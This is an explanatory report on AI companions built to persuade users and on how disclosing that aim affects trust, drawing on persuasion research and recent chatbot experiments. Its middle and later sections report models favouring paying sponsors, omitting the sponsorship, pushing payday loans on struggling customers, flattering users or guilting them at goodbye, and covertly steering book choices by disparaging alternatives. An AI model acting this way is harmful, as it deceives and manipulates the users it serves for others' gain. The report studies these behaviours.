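# What happens to trust when users learn an AI companion was designed to persuade them

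## AI companions, persuasive goals and the meaning of trust

An AI companion is a conversational AI product built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with its user. People use companions for company, comfort, romance and role-play. The firms that run them depend on subscriptions and, increasingly, advertising for revenue, so they have reasons to influence users. A persuasive goal is an aim that the operator or a sponsor gives the system to change what the user believes, buys or does.

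Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion most evenings for eight months. The app has stored her complaints about bad sleep, her money worries and her sister's name. One night the companion recommends an herbal sleep remedy, and she buys it. A week later she reads in the app's settings that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. She might now doubt that the remedy works, that the companion has been honest with her, or that it was ever on her side. She might also not mind, and she might keep taking the remedy whatever she now thinks of the companion.

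Researchers disagree about how people will react. Some hold that people who recognise an attempt at persuasion resist it and trust its source less. Others argue that disclosure barely changes what people do, and still others that trust survives if the attempt is disclosed but not if it is concealed. Comparing these views requires defining "trust" and "disclosure" carefully, because each term has several meanings.

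### What a companion is, and who uses one

A general assistant answers a question and the session ends. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion as a product that remembers what the user said last week, raises subjects unprompted and keeps the conversation going. Both run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The companion adds a written persona, stored memories about the user, and cues that make the output seem human without improving the answers, such as typing indicators, pauses and the odd "um". Whether a product is a companion depends on what it does rather than how it is marketed, and the legal definitions in California and New York take a similar approach.

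Figures for companion apps as a whole are incomplete. Rijo cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted 337 revenue-earning companion apps in mid-2025, with about 220 million downloads and $221 million in consumer spending to date. In the first half of 2026, romantic and adult apps alone earned $162.8 million, about twice what the entire category had earned in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 5% of users pay for a subscription, so operators need other sources of revenue.

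The most detailed numbers for a single company come from the bankruptcy case of Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters made by other users. The company filed for protection from its creditors on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the chief executive's sworn declaration that the app has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising brought in $2.5 million that month, up from $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month. The two-hour average is hard to interpret because it is unclear from the declaration whether the figure dates from before or after the company shut under-18s out of open-ended chat, which took several months from October 2025. In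 *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running and that it would shut the platform down if no buyer offered to keep it going.

### How a persuasive goal gets in

The simplest way to make a companion persuasive is to give it a hidden instruction. An operator writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. It only needs one line telling the companion to mention a partner's sleep products when sleep comes up. That line is easy to change, and it can promote a political cause just as well as a brand. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model might tilt its answer on a political issue towards whichever party had paid. The same essay cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models did about as well as people at shifting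 attitudes and behaviour, so such a line could well have an effect.

To train an AI companion for engagement, a developer scores replies by how long users stay or whether they return the next day, then adjusts the model to produce more of the replies that score well. The model may learn to flatter users, or to plead with users and make them feel guilty when they say goodbye, although nobody wrote an instruction asking for either. This is a problem for any disclosure rule because there is no sponsor to name and no instruction to publish.

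Advertisers can also pay for a place in the conversation, either beside the reply under a label or within its wording. An industry now sells these placements. Rijo lists Kontext, which raised $10 million in April 2025 to put contextual advertising into generative AI apps, and PubMatic, which opened the same inventory to automated ad buying that December. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of platforms that combine subscriptions with advertising, attributes the appeal to the AI model's ability to interpret a user's needs, which improves both the help it gives and the ads it matches to the user.

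Selling subscriptions is the most familiar persuasive goal and perhaps the oddest in a companion. The subscription offers more of the companion, so the user has trouble telling the sales pitch from the relationship.

### Who carries advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear in a labelled space below the reply for users of the Free plan and of Go, a paid plan. OpenAI selects ads using the current conversation and, if the user leaves personalisation on, past chats and stored memories. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, and it keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, Free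 users can opt out of ads but then get fewer daily messages.

OpenAI also promises "answer independence", meaning that ads run on separate systems and do not influence what ChatGPT says. If OpenAI keeps this promise, the opening case could not happen in ChatGPT, because the companion in that case makes the paid recommendation in its own voice. However, users cannot check the promise from inside the chat, and OpenAI's ad rules change quickly. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026 the company had changed them four times since March and had begun to accept some health and finance advertisers.

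Meta uses adults' conversations with Meta AI in its advertising. A working group of Japan's communications ministry recorded the practice in its 2026 check on large platforms, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025), a blog post from a firm that sells a rival, privacy-focused assistant, says this began on December 16, 2025. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use data about what people do on other companies' sites and apps to help personalise both the chatbot's replies and the ads, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*. Google places ads inside its search engine's AI-written answers. Southern (2026) examined these ads in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*.

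Character.AI is the only one of these products that is primarily a companion, and it has sold in-app advertising through several networks since mid-2025. In November 2026, the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy case that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit users' chats after a sale, as Rijo (2026) reported in *What the therapist bot heard*. A user may confide in a companion and encounter its persuasive goal only after it changes owners.

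### What models do when interests conflict

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models would favour a sponsor over the person they were talking to. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to, so it could side with the customer without disobeying its instructions. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They let the model infer whether the customer was well off or poor from details such as occupation. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a brand could not distort the result.

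Two of the study's figures are widely quoted, and they measure different behaviours. One is for Grok 4.1 Fast, which was asked by a customer to recommend one of two flights. It chose the sponsored flight, which cost almost twice as much, in 83% of trials, averaged over the conditions. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

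When a poor customer had already asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on brought up the sponsored alternative in 94% of trials. Averaged over all conditions, the rate was 88%. These rates don't measure how many customers would have switched. When the model raised the sponsored flight with these poor customers, it spoke more favourably of that flight in only 18% of cases.

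Across all models, well-off customers got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time and poor customers 48.6%, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues report a margin of 6.6 points for the 64.1% figure, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57.5% to 70.7%.

To see what drives the choice, the researchers then varied the commission and the customer's wealth and fitted this model to the results:

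$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth, $r$ is the commission rate, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $\alpha$ is the model's fixed preference for the sponsor, $\beta$ is the weight it gives to the customer's loss, and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the company's gain. Almost all models had a moderate to high $\alpha$. Most also responded to the customer's loss, but they responded far less consistently to the size of the commission. So the typical model favoured the sponsor because the prompt mentioned one, and the amount the company stood to gain had little effect.

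The most relevant result for disclosure is that when models brought up the sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, even though Claude was among the models least likely to push the more expensive flight. The same models hid prices much less often (21%), and the researchers detected no false statements about any flight. The models commonly made a truthful recommendation but left out the payment, as in the case of the woman with the sleep remedy.

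Many models favoured the customer more when the prompt told them to serve only the customer, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiments on twelve models and finds that a short counter-prompt from the user, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removes the bias towards the sponsor in all of them, except when the product is harmful. In the original study, every model tested on predatory payday loans, apart from Claude 4.5 Opus, recommended them to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time. Users are also unlikely to add a counter-prompt unless they already suspect bias.

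None of these experiments involved an AI companion. The assistants had no persona and no memory of the customer, most of the tests concerned flight prices, and the customers were scripted. The experiments show that a single suggestive line can lead a model to favour a sponsor, but not whether the model would favour it more strongly after storing eight months of a user's confidences.

### The parts of trust

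Trust here means the user's willingness to be vulnerable to the system because they expect it to be able, honest and on their side. Roger Mayer and two co-authors called these expectations ability, integrity and benevolence in their 1995 model of trust between people. A user can lose one of them and keep the others. When the woman learns of the payment, she has new reason to doubt the companion's honesty and goodwill. She has much less reason to doubt its ability, because it still knows as much about sleep as it did before, and a sponsored remedy can still be good.

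Researchers usually measure these beliefs by questionnaire. Participants rate, often from 1 to 7, how much they agree that the assistant is competent, tells them the truth, or acts in their interest, and the researcher averages the items for each belief. A single question such as "How much do you trust it?" is quicker, but a lower score could reflect a drop in any of the three beliefs. Willingness to be vulnerable needs separate questions, such as whether the person would share a secret with the system or let it make a purchase unsupervised.

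Reliance is acting on what the system says, and researchers measure it by watching choices. They count how many people pick the recommended product, or they compute the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Reliance on a chatbot's advice can be measured by how far people move their own estimates toward it. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 from the chatbot and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People can keep relying on a chatbot they no longer trust, out of habit or because they have no better adviser. An experiment therefore needs to record both trust ratings and behaviour, such as purchases, to show whether trust survived and whether behaviour changed.

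Warmth is easy to confuse with goodwill. Studies measure warmth by asking users how friendly or caring a system seems, whereas goodwill is a belief about whose interests the system serves. Most customers who find a salesman charming still know that he works for the seller. AI companions are designed to seem warm, so a study that treats warmth as trust will overstate how much users trust them.

Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, observed several of these gaps in ordinary use. For four weeks in 2024, 27 young Swedes and Norwegians used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, however they liked and answered three rounds of open-ended questions. Several followed its suggestions on small matters (one successfully cooked a carbonara) but refused to believe it on facts they could not check. Its friendliness appealed to people, but some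 found it fake, "like a system to stroke one's ego", and trusted the chatbot less for it. Participants also brought up commercial motives without any formal notice to prompt them. "It keeps sending me adverts," one complained, and took this as proof that the whole thing was about money. Doubts about Snapchat as a company extended to the chatbot.

The researchers recruited a small sample from their own networks, and no participant formed a strong bond with My AI. The study is good evidence that usefulness, warmth and trust don't always go together in daily life, but it is only suggestive about people who have had a companion for years.

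### What a notice can reveal

An operator can tell a user four different things, and the woman in the opening case would learn something different from each.

She learns from identity disclosure that she is talking to an AI, but even a perfect identity notice would leave her unaware of the payment. After eight months she presumably knows she is talking to an AI, though some companions claim to be human. In *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on several companion platforms, "Are you human?" Characters on Character.AI and Kindroid answered yes, and two chatbots on Nastia gave opposite answers. Some chatbots were plainly staying in role, including one playing Oscar Wilde, and a user who chose him may not take the reply literally.

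Sponsorship disclosure, such as the label under a ChatGPT ad, shows the user that someone paid for the recommendation. It suits paid placement but doesn't cover a companion whose training rewards long sessions, because no outside party is paying.

Intent disclosure goes further and states what the operator has told the system to persuade her of, sometimes by showing the instructions themselves. She would read that the companion has been told to bring up this brand whenever she mentions sleep. It also covers goals without a sponsor, such as winning support for a cause or selling the operator's own subscription.

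Personalisation disclosure shows a user what information the system used to tailor a message to her. She might learn that a remedy appeared because she had complained of sleepless nights, or that her money worries determined the price she saw. OpenAI offers a version of this in a menu item under each ad that explains why the user is seeing it. A user could see the sponsorship label without learning how her information was used, and she may be more hurt by that use if she shared the information with the companion in confidence.

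## The view that people who recognise persuasion resist it and trust less

Consumer researchers have studied for decades how people react when they recognise a sales pitch, and most of them expected people to become wary. Applied to AI companions, this view predicts that any notice that makes the persuasive goal plain will lower both trust and reliance. The woman who discovers that a payment was behind the sleep remedy her companion recommended should think less of the companion and be slower to buy what it recommends next time. A detailed theory and two large meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) support this view, though more firmly for people's opinions of the message than for their opinions of its source.

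### How a friendly act turns into a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced the theory in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, arguing that earlier research had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. A shopper, for example, has dealt with many salespeople and tried to persuade friends herself, and she applies what she learned to each new encounter. In the model, she is the target and whoever is trying to influence her is the agent. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe how the idea has since spread through consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

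The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge covers the subject of the message, such as what she knows about insomnia and herbal remedies. Agent knowledge covers the persuader's character, skills and aims. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics sellers use, why those tactics should work, and how a buyer can deal with them. It also includes whether she thinks a tactic is fair, so she can resent a sales technique even if she thinks it is clever.

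A companion complicates agent knowledge. After eight months the woman knows a good deal about the character she talks to, but perhaps nothing about the company that writes its instructions or the manufacturer that pays the company. When she reads about the payment, she has to decide whether she has learned something about the character, the company or the manufacturer. The young Snapchat users who distrusted the company carried that distrust to its chatbot, so people may not distinguish a chatbot from the company behind it.

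Persuasion knowledge matters most when someone recognises a tactic in what she had taken for an ordinary act. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Suppose an AI companion asks a user every evening how she slept, and she takes the question as concern. Then she learns that the system has an instruction to bring up a remedy whenever sleep is mentioned. The same question now looks like the opening of a sales pitch. She may also wonder which of the past eight months' questions about her sleep were meant to sell her something, whereas an ordinary advertisement would give her much less to reinterpret.

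She also has good reason to change her mind about the remedy, even if she takes no offence. Suppose half of all sleep remedies work, and an unpaid adviser recommends 80% of the ones that work and 20% of the ones that don't. That adviser's recommendation raises the chance that a remedy works from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. An adviser who recommends whatever the sponsor sells would do so whether or not it worked, so the chance stays at 50%. Real sponsorship usually falls between these two, but the payment always affects how much weight the advice deserves.

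Friestad and Wright use "coping" as a neutral term for what the target does next. She has goals of her own, such as getting some sleep, and she uses what she knows about persuasion to pursue them. She could reject the recommendation, ask for unsponsored alternatives, or buy the remedy because it looks good and the price is fair. The theory therefore predicts that people handle a message differently once they recognise it as persuasion, but not whether they turn against it.

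Later researchers often treated persuasion knowledge and scepticism as a pair because they so often found them together. But in *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed in four studies that people who draw on their persuasion knowledge can find a persuader more credible when the tactic itself is credible. If a seller invites customers to check an independent test, a customer who recognises this as a tactic may well trust the seller more. A hidden payment does not seem to be a tactic of this kind.

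### When a motive comes to mind

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether shoppers suspect a salesperson depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind, which they called accessibility, and on whether the shopper has enough spare attention to work the motive out. A compliment from a shop assistant brings the motive to mind more easily just before a purchase than just after it. When the motive was obvious, both busy shoppers and unoccupied observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy shoppers tended to miss it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

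People in a conversation are usually occupied with following what the other side says and thinking of a reply. A user confiding in a companion about money is at least as occupied, and she sees none of the price tags and tills that remind shoppers that somebody is selling. This makes it hard for her to recognise a persuasive goal unaided. A notice disclosing that goal should help her a great deal, because she no longer has to infer it.

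A notice can help a user recognise persuasion only if she sees it. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviews 21 studies of notices on sponsored articles, programmes and posts. In a considerable number of them, participants were often unaware of the notice. In one experiment, 29% of people who read a labelled advertorial (an advertisement laid out like an article) recalled the label. In studies of television and film, 16% to 76% of viewers remembered the notice. An eye-tracking experiment compared three notice designs in a police series, and the share of viewers who looked at the notice ranged from 8% to 94%. In a study of a lifestyle programme, the notice affected persuasion knowledge only among viewers who recalled seeing it.

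Defenders of this view can cite these figures, because if many participants never saw the notice, average results understate its effect on those who did. The woman who reads about the payment in her settings has certainly noticed it.

### Warnings, reactance and resistance

People may also resist for a reason that has little to do with evidence. Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Someone in this state pushes back to show that the choice is still hers, and she doesn't need a counter-argument. If the woman refuses a remedy she would otherwise have bought, purely because somebody was steering her towards it, she is showing reactance, and her opinion of the remedy might not have changed.

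Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined experiments on forewarning, in which researchers tell people that someone is about to try to change their minds. In 17 studies, researchers measured attitudes after the message, and people who had been warned moved less towards it than people who had not (d = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.28). The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, so results from different scales can be compared. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Sixteen of the 17 results pointed towards resistance.

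In seven studies that included a control group given neither the warning nor the message, forewarned people still ended up closer to the message's position than the control group did (d = 0.21).

Warnings produced more resistance when the topic mattered to people. The researchers varied this in six experiments, for instance by telling students that a new university policy would start either immediately or years later. Resistance was strong when the stakes were personal and near (d = −0.92) and absent when they were not (d = −0.01). Resistance also required thought. When experimenters distracted people with an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect. When they asked people to write down their thoughts in that interval, resistance rose to d = −0.64.

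Wood and Quinn conclude that forewarned people resist mainly by building up arguments for their own side. That counts against reactance, a response to threatened freedom, as the main explanation. So does a comparison between kinds of warning. When experimenters announced only that someone would try to persuade the participants, the resistance effect was −0.45. When they gave only the topic and the position, without mentioning persuasion, it was −0.42. If threatened freedom were the cause, announcing persuasive intent should have produced clearly more resistance than giving the topic and position.

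A warning can briefly have the opposite effect. In 20 studies, researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, and people had already shifted towards the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37). They shifted most when they expected an expert (0.71) and not at all when they expected a peer (−0.04). Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument concede early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared when experimenters said the message had been cancelled. Users who see a companion as an expert might also concede early when they read a warning, and a researcher who tested them then could mistake the concession for trust.

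These experiments suggest that a user would resist a persuasive goal more if it concerned her sleep or savings than if it concerned a trivial matter, provided she has time to think. They apply only indirectly to the opening case. All the messages argued against something participants already believed, whereas the woman had no prior objection to herbal remedies. The warnings came at most 15 minutes before the message, and Wood and Quinn left out experiments in which the warning came afterwards. They analysed attitudes to the topic and have no results on trust in the person delivering the message.

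### The effect of disclosure across 61 papers

Closer evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020). It combines 473 effect sizes from 61 papers, which contain 57 separate data sets and cover nearly 279,000 people. Each effect size compares people who saw sponsored content with a disclosure notice to people who saw it without one. The content included product placement in films and television, advertorials, sponsored blog posts and games built around a brand. A positive correlation below means that disclosure raised the outcome, and a negative one means that disclosure lowered it.

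| Outcome | Effect sizes | Average correlation | Significant at p < .05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the persuasive intent | 63 | .257 | Yes |
| Recognition of the content as advertising | 50 | .255 | Yes |
| Resistance (such as scepticism or feeling deceived) | 32 | .110 | Yes |
| Credibility of the source or message | 82 | −.132 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | 89 | −.108 | Yes |
| Evaluation of the source | 27 | −.054 | No |
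| Behavioural intention (such as intending to buy) | 66 | −.023 | No |

Notices mostly had the effect regulators want, making people better at recognising advertising and understanding its purpose. People also became somewhat more resistant and somewhat less inclined to believe what they saw, and these effects all fit the view. But people's intentions hardly changed. Eisend and colleagues had data on more than 137,000 people for that outcome, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of small samples.

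Correlations of this size are hard to picture. If the groups with and without a notice are equally large, the correlation for credibility converts to d like this:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2(-0.132)}{\sqrt{1-0.0174}} \approx -0.27$$

On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a drop of about 0.4 points, for example from 4.8 to 4.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of people without a notice would rate credibility higher than the average person with one, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect. The equivalent drops are about 0.16 points for evaluation of the source and 0.07 for behavioural intention. Differences on the original questionnaires would be slightly smaller, because Eisend and colleagues adjusted the correlations upwards to correct for imprecise measurement.

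### Spotting an advertisement and understanding its intent

Eisend and colleagues also tried to trace how disclosure has these effects. They fitted a path model, which uses the correlations among several variables to estimate how strongly each is linked to the next in a proposed chain. The chain starts with disclosure and separates two parts of persuasion knowledge: recognising that something is an advertisement, and understanding that it is meant to change one's mind or sell something.

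Disclosure is linked to recognition with a strength of .255. It is linked to understanding both directly (.182) and through recognition, because people who recognise an advertisement are more likely to understand its purpose (.294). Adding the two routes gives .182 + .255 × .294 = .257, the correlation for understanding in the table.

Recognition and understanding were then associated with different outcomes. People who recognised the advertisement remembered the brand better (a total effect of .363), presumably because the notice drew their attention to it, but they did not think significantly worse of it (−.023). People who understood the intent did think worse of the brand (−.326), but did not remember it significantly better. A little over half of the −.326 is a direct link between understanding and attitude, and most of the rest is explained by greater resistance and lower credibility.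 *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which the strategies readers used to resist a sponsored post also helped explain why disclosure made it less persuasive.

The model helps explain why disclosure has such a modest overall effect. Multiplying the link from disclosure to understanding (.257) by the link from understanding to attitude (−.326) gives about −.084, close to the −.077 that Eisend and colleagues report for all the indirect routes together. Understanding the intent seems to hurt attitudes toward a brand a fair amount, but an ordinary notice only slightly improves people's understanding. If so, a companion's operator would lose more goodwill by spelling out exactly what the system was designed to sell than by adding a small "sponsored" label. Experimenters have since begun to test this prediction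 with chatbots.

The figure of −.326 needs careful interpretation, however, because researchers can randomly assign who sees a notice but not who understands it. Someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a selling motive behind its posts, in which case the dislike would come before the understanding. Several links in the chain also rest on very little data; the one between understanding and resistance comes from three correlations. The final outcome in the model is attitudes to a brand, and it does not include what people thought of the blogger or the programme.

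### Timing, wording and age

The studies averaged in the table differ widely, and the largest differences relate to when the notice appeared. When it came after the sponsored content, its correlation with credibility was −.423, a drop of about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale by the conversion used above. When it came before or during the content, the correlation was −.014, a drop of about 0.04 points. Attitudes to the brand followed the same pattern (−.348 after, −.048 before or during).

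This result comes closest to the case of the woman who learns of the payment a week after buying the remedy. It is also hard to explain on this view, because people who got a late notice understood the persuasive intent about as well as everyone else (.278 against .254), so better understanding can't account for the extra damage. One explanation is the change of meaning, since people who find out late that they were looking at an advertisement have to take back a judgement they had already made. But they also learn that someone kept quiet, and they may be reacting to that. The credibility figure for late notices rests on only 15 effect sizes, largely from different studies than the figures for earlier notices, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

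Wording also matters, and its effects don't fit well with the view that knowledge by itself breeds distrust. When the notice mentioned the intent to persuade, people understood that intent much better (.449 against .203). The path model predicts that they should also have become noticeably more negative. Their attitudes to the brand were lower (−.171 against −.094), but credibility suffered less (−.087 against −.139), and neither difference was significant. Notices containing the word "advertising" had about twice the effect on recognition of those without it (.418 against .204) and left credibility intact (.008 against −.150). The difference in credibility was significant, which suggests that people can be told plainly that they are looking at an advertisement and believe it no less, though only six effect sizes involved the word.

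Eisend and colleagues also provide a check on whether average effects are small because so many people miss the notice. In samples where everyone was aware of the notice, disclosure increased recognition more (.396 against .209), but the loss of credibility was hardly any greater (−.161 against −.127, not a significant difference). Missed notices probably explain some of why disclosure has a small effect on recognition, but not much of why it has a small effect on trust.

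Disclosure helped adults recognise advertising (.300) but had almost no effect on recognition among children and adolescents (.019). Adults liked the brand less after a notice (−.126), while the young participants if anything liked it slightly more (.067). People develop persuasion knowledge over years of experience, and adults may also need time to learn how an unfamiliar kind of selling works. An adult who recognises a car dealer's tactics, for example, may not yet have learned that an app can use her sister's name to keep her attention.

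Other comparisons suggest that the reaction also depends on when and where people see a notice, and for what product. The penalty for brands shrank over the years of data collection, perhaps because people got used to seeing notices. Credibility fell much more in American samples (−.232) than elsewhere (−.031). It also fell more for products that people care little about (−.301) than for products that matter to them (−.036), the opposite of what one would expect from the forewarning experiments. Wood and Quinn measured movement towards a message rather than belief in it, so the two sets of findings are not directly comparable, but the contrast still makes it risky to predict how users would react to a paid recommendation about something as personal as sleep.

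### What people thought of the source

What matters most for a companion is what users come to think of it. The nearest equivalent in research on sponsored content is source evaluation, meaning people's opinion of the blogger, video maker, game or platform that carried the message. It fell less than any other kind of evaluation that Eisend and colleagues examined, and only behavioural intention moved less. Their abstract lists source evaluation among the things that disclosure reduced, but the reported result is significant only at p < .1, not the usual .05, and their table of correlations does not mark it as significant. With 27 effect sizes from 11 data sets, the analysis could have missed a small real drop. Still, the best available summary of this research does not establish that people think less of a source when they learn that someone paid it.

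The evidence for a fall in credibility is stronger, and measures of credibility include trustworthiness and integrity, which come close to the belief that a companion is honest. But the category combines belief in the message with belief in the source, so the average can fall whether readers stop believing one post about a face cream or stop believing the blogger altogether.

Typical participants in these experiments also had little trust to lose. They watched a programme or read a post that researchers had chosen for them, and they had never confided in whoever made it. A person with a long-standing companion might react far more strongly, because learning about the persuasion can change what months of conversation mean to her. She might also react less, because she has all her beliefs about the companion's character to set against a single line in a settings menu. Persuasion knowledge and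 agent knowledge have opposite effects here, and Friestad and Wright give no rule for deciding which is stronger. Studies of influencers and their followers are closer to her situation.

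## The view that disclosure barely changes what people do

Research on sponsored content suggests that people can think worse of an adviser and still take the advice. Notices lowered credibility but hardly changed what people intended to buy. Some researchers go further and argue that disclosure gives people little protection, because many never see the notice, many who see it don't use it to discount the advice, and a notice can even make the advice harder to refuse. If these researchers are right, the woman who read about the payment behind her sleep remedy may feel let down by her companion but still order another bottle.

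Much of the evidence for this view concerns human advisers with something to gain, such as doctors who earn referral fees. More recently, researchers have tested chatbots that advertise.

### Notices that people miss

Readers can see where an advertisement next to an article begins and ends, but in a chat, the model that writes a useful answer can also put a sales pitch in half a sentence of it.

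Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested advertising disclosure in a chatbot before ChatGPT carried advertising. They built a website that looked like ChatGPT, had the model infer each user's interests and personality from the conversation, and told it to mention a matching product in its replies. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a disclosure in the corner of the screen. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no advertisements. Very few people clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. Participants often noticed the product mentions but did not think of them as advertising.

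Participants' ratings fit the view that recognising persuasion lowers trust. They found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies with none. When the advertisements were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. So the label lowered trust even though about half the people who could have seen it missed the advertisements. With roughly 60 people in each group, the 49% figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The models are also now old. A newer, much larger experiment measured choices.

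### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

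On the search page, sponsored books appeared at the top of the results. In the simplest chat version, the model showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally. In the persuasion version, it had instructions to talk users into choosing sponsored books. Another group faced the same persuasion, but the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. For the last group, the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

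| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
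| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books first achieved little. People picked sponsored books more than twice as often when the model was instructed to persuade them as they did in the neutral chat. The warning and labels together lowered that rate by only 5.7 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. The five models did not differ significantly within any condition.

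After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. Fewer than a quarter of people in the persuasion condition noticed anything. Those who did were usually right about the books (80.1%), so the difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all.

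Six in ten people reported no bias even when the researchers had warned them beforehand and labelled the sponsored books. Some of them probably saw the labels but did not count an openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not use this to judge what the chatbot was telling them.

### Why a label may not help

The tactics in the transcripts suggest why disclosure barely changes what people do. Salvi and colleagues coded each book description for eleven tactics and compared how often the models used them for sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. The models added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points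 more often. They rarely made false claims about sponsored books (a 3-point difference).

The researchers then estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with success, holding the others constant. Caveats about the competing books had the strongest association. A conversation in which the model hedged about every unsponsored book and never about a sponsored one was 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one that treated all books alike. The figure was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the competitors and 11.8 for personalisation. Lavish praise had no detectable association with success, probably because nearly every conversation contained it. The models chose their tactics in response to each reader, so these figures don't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

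Disclosure may barely change what people do if the label is in the wrong place. When an AI model recommends five books and labels one "Sponsored", a reader has a reason to discount the praise for that book. She has no particular reason to suspect that the model described the other four less warmly to make it look better. A companion could sell a sleep remedy the same way, by sounding doubtful whenever the user mentions seeing a doctor or giving up coffee, and a label on the remedy would not alert the user to this.

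Models told to hide their aim used gentler tactics. Personalisation fell by about half, and flat descriptions of other books almost disappeared. Measured differences in tactics and wording account for over 90% of the resulting drop in persuasion, from 61.2% to 40.7%. The concealed version still persuaded many people, and hardly more of them reported bias than people using the search page.

### How much the null result rules out

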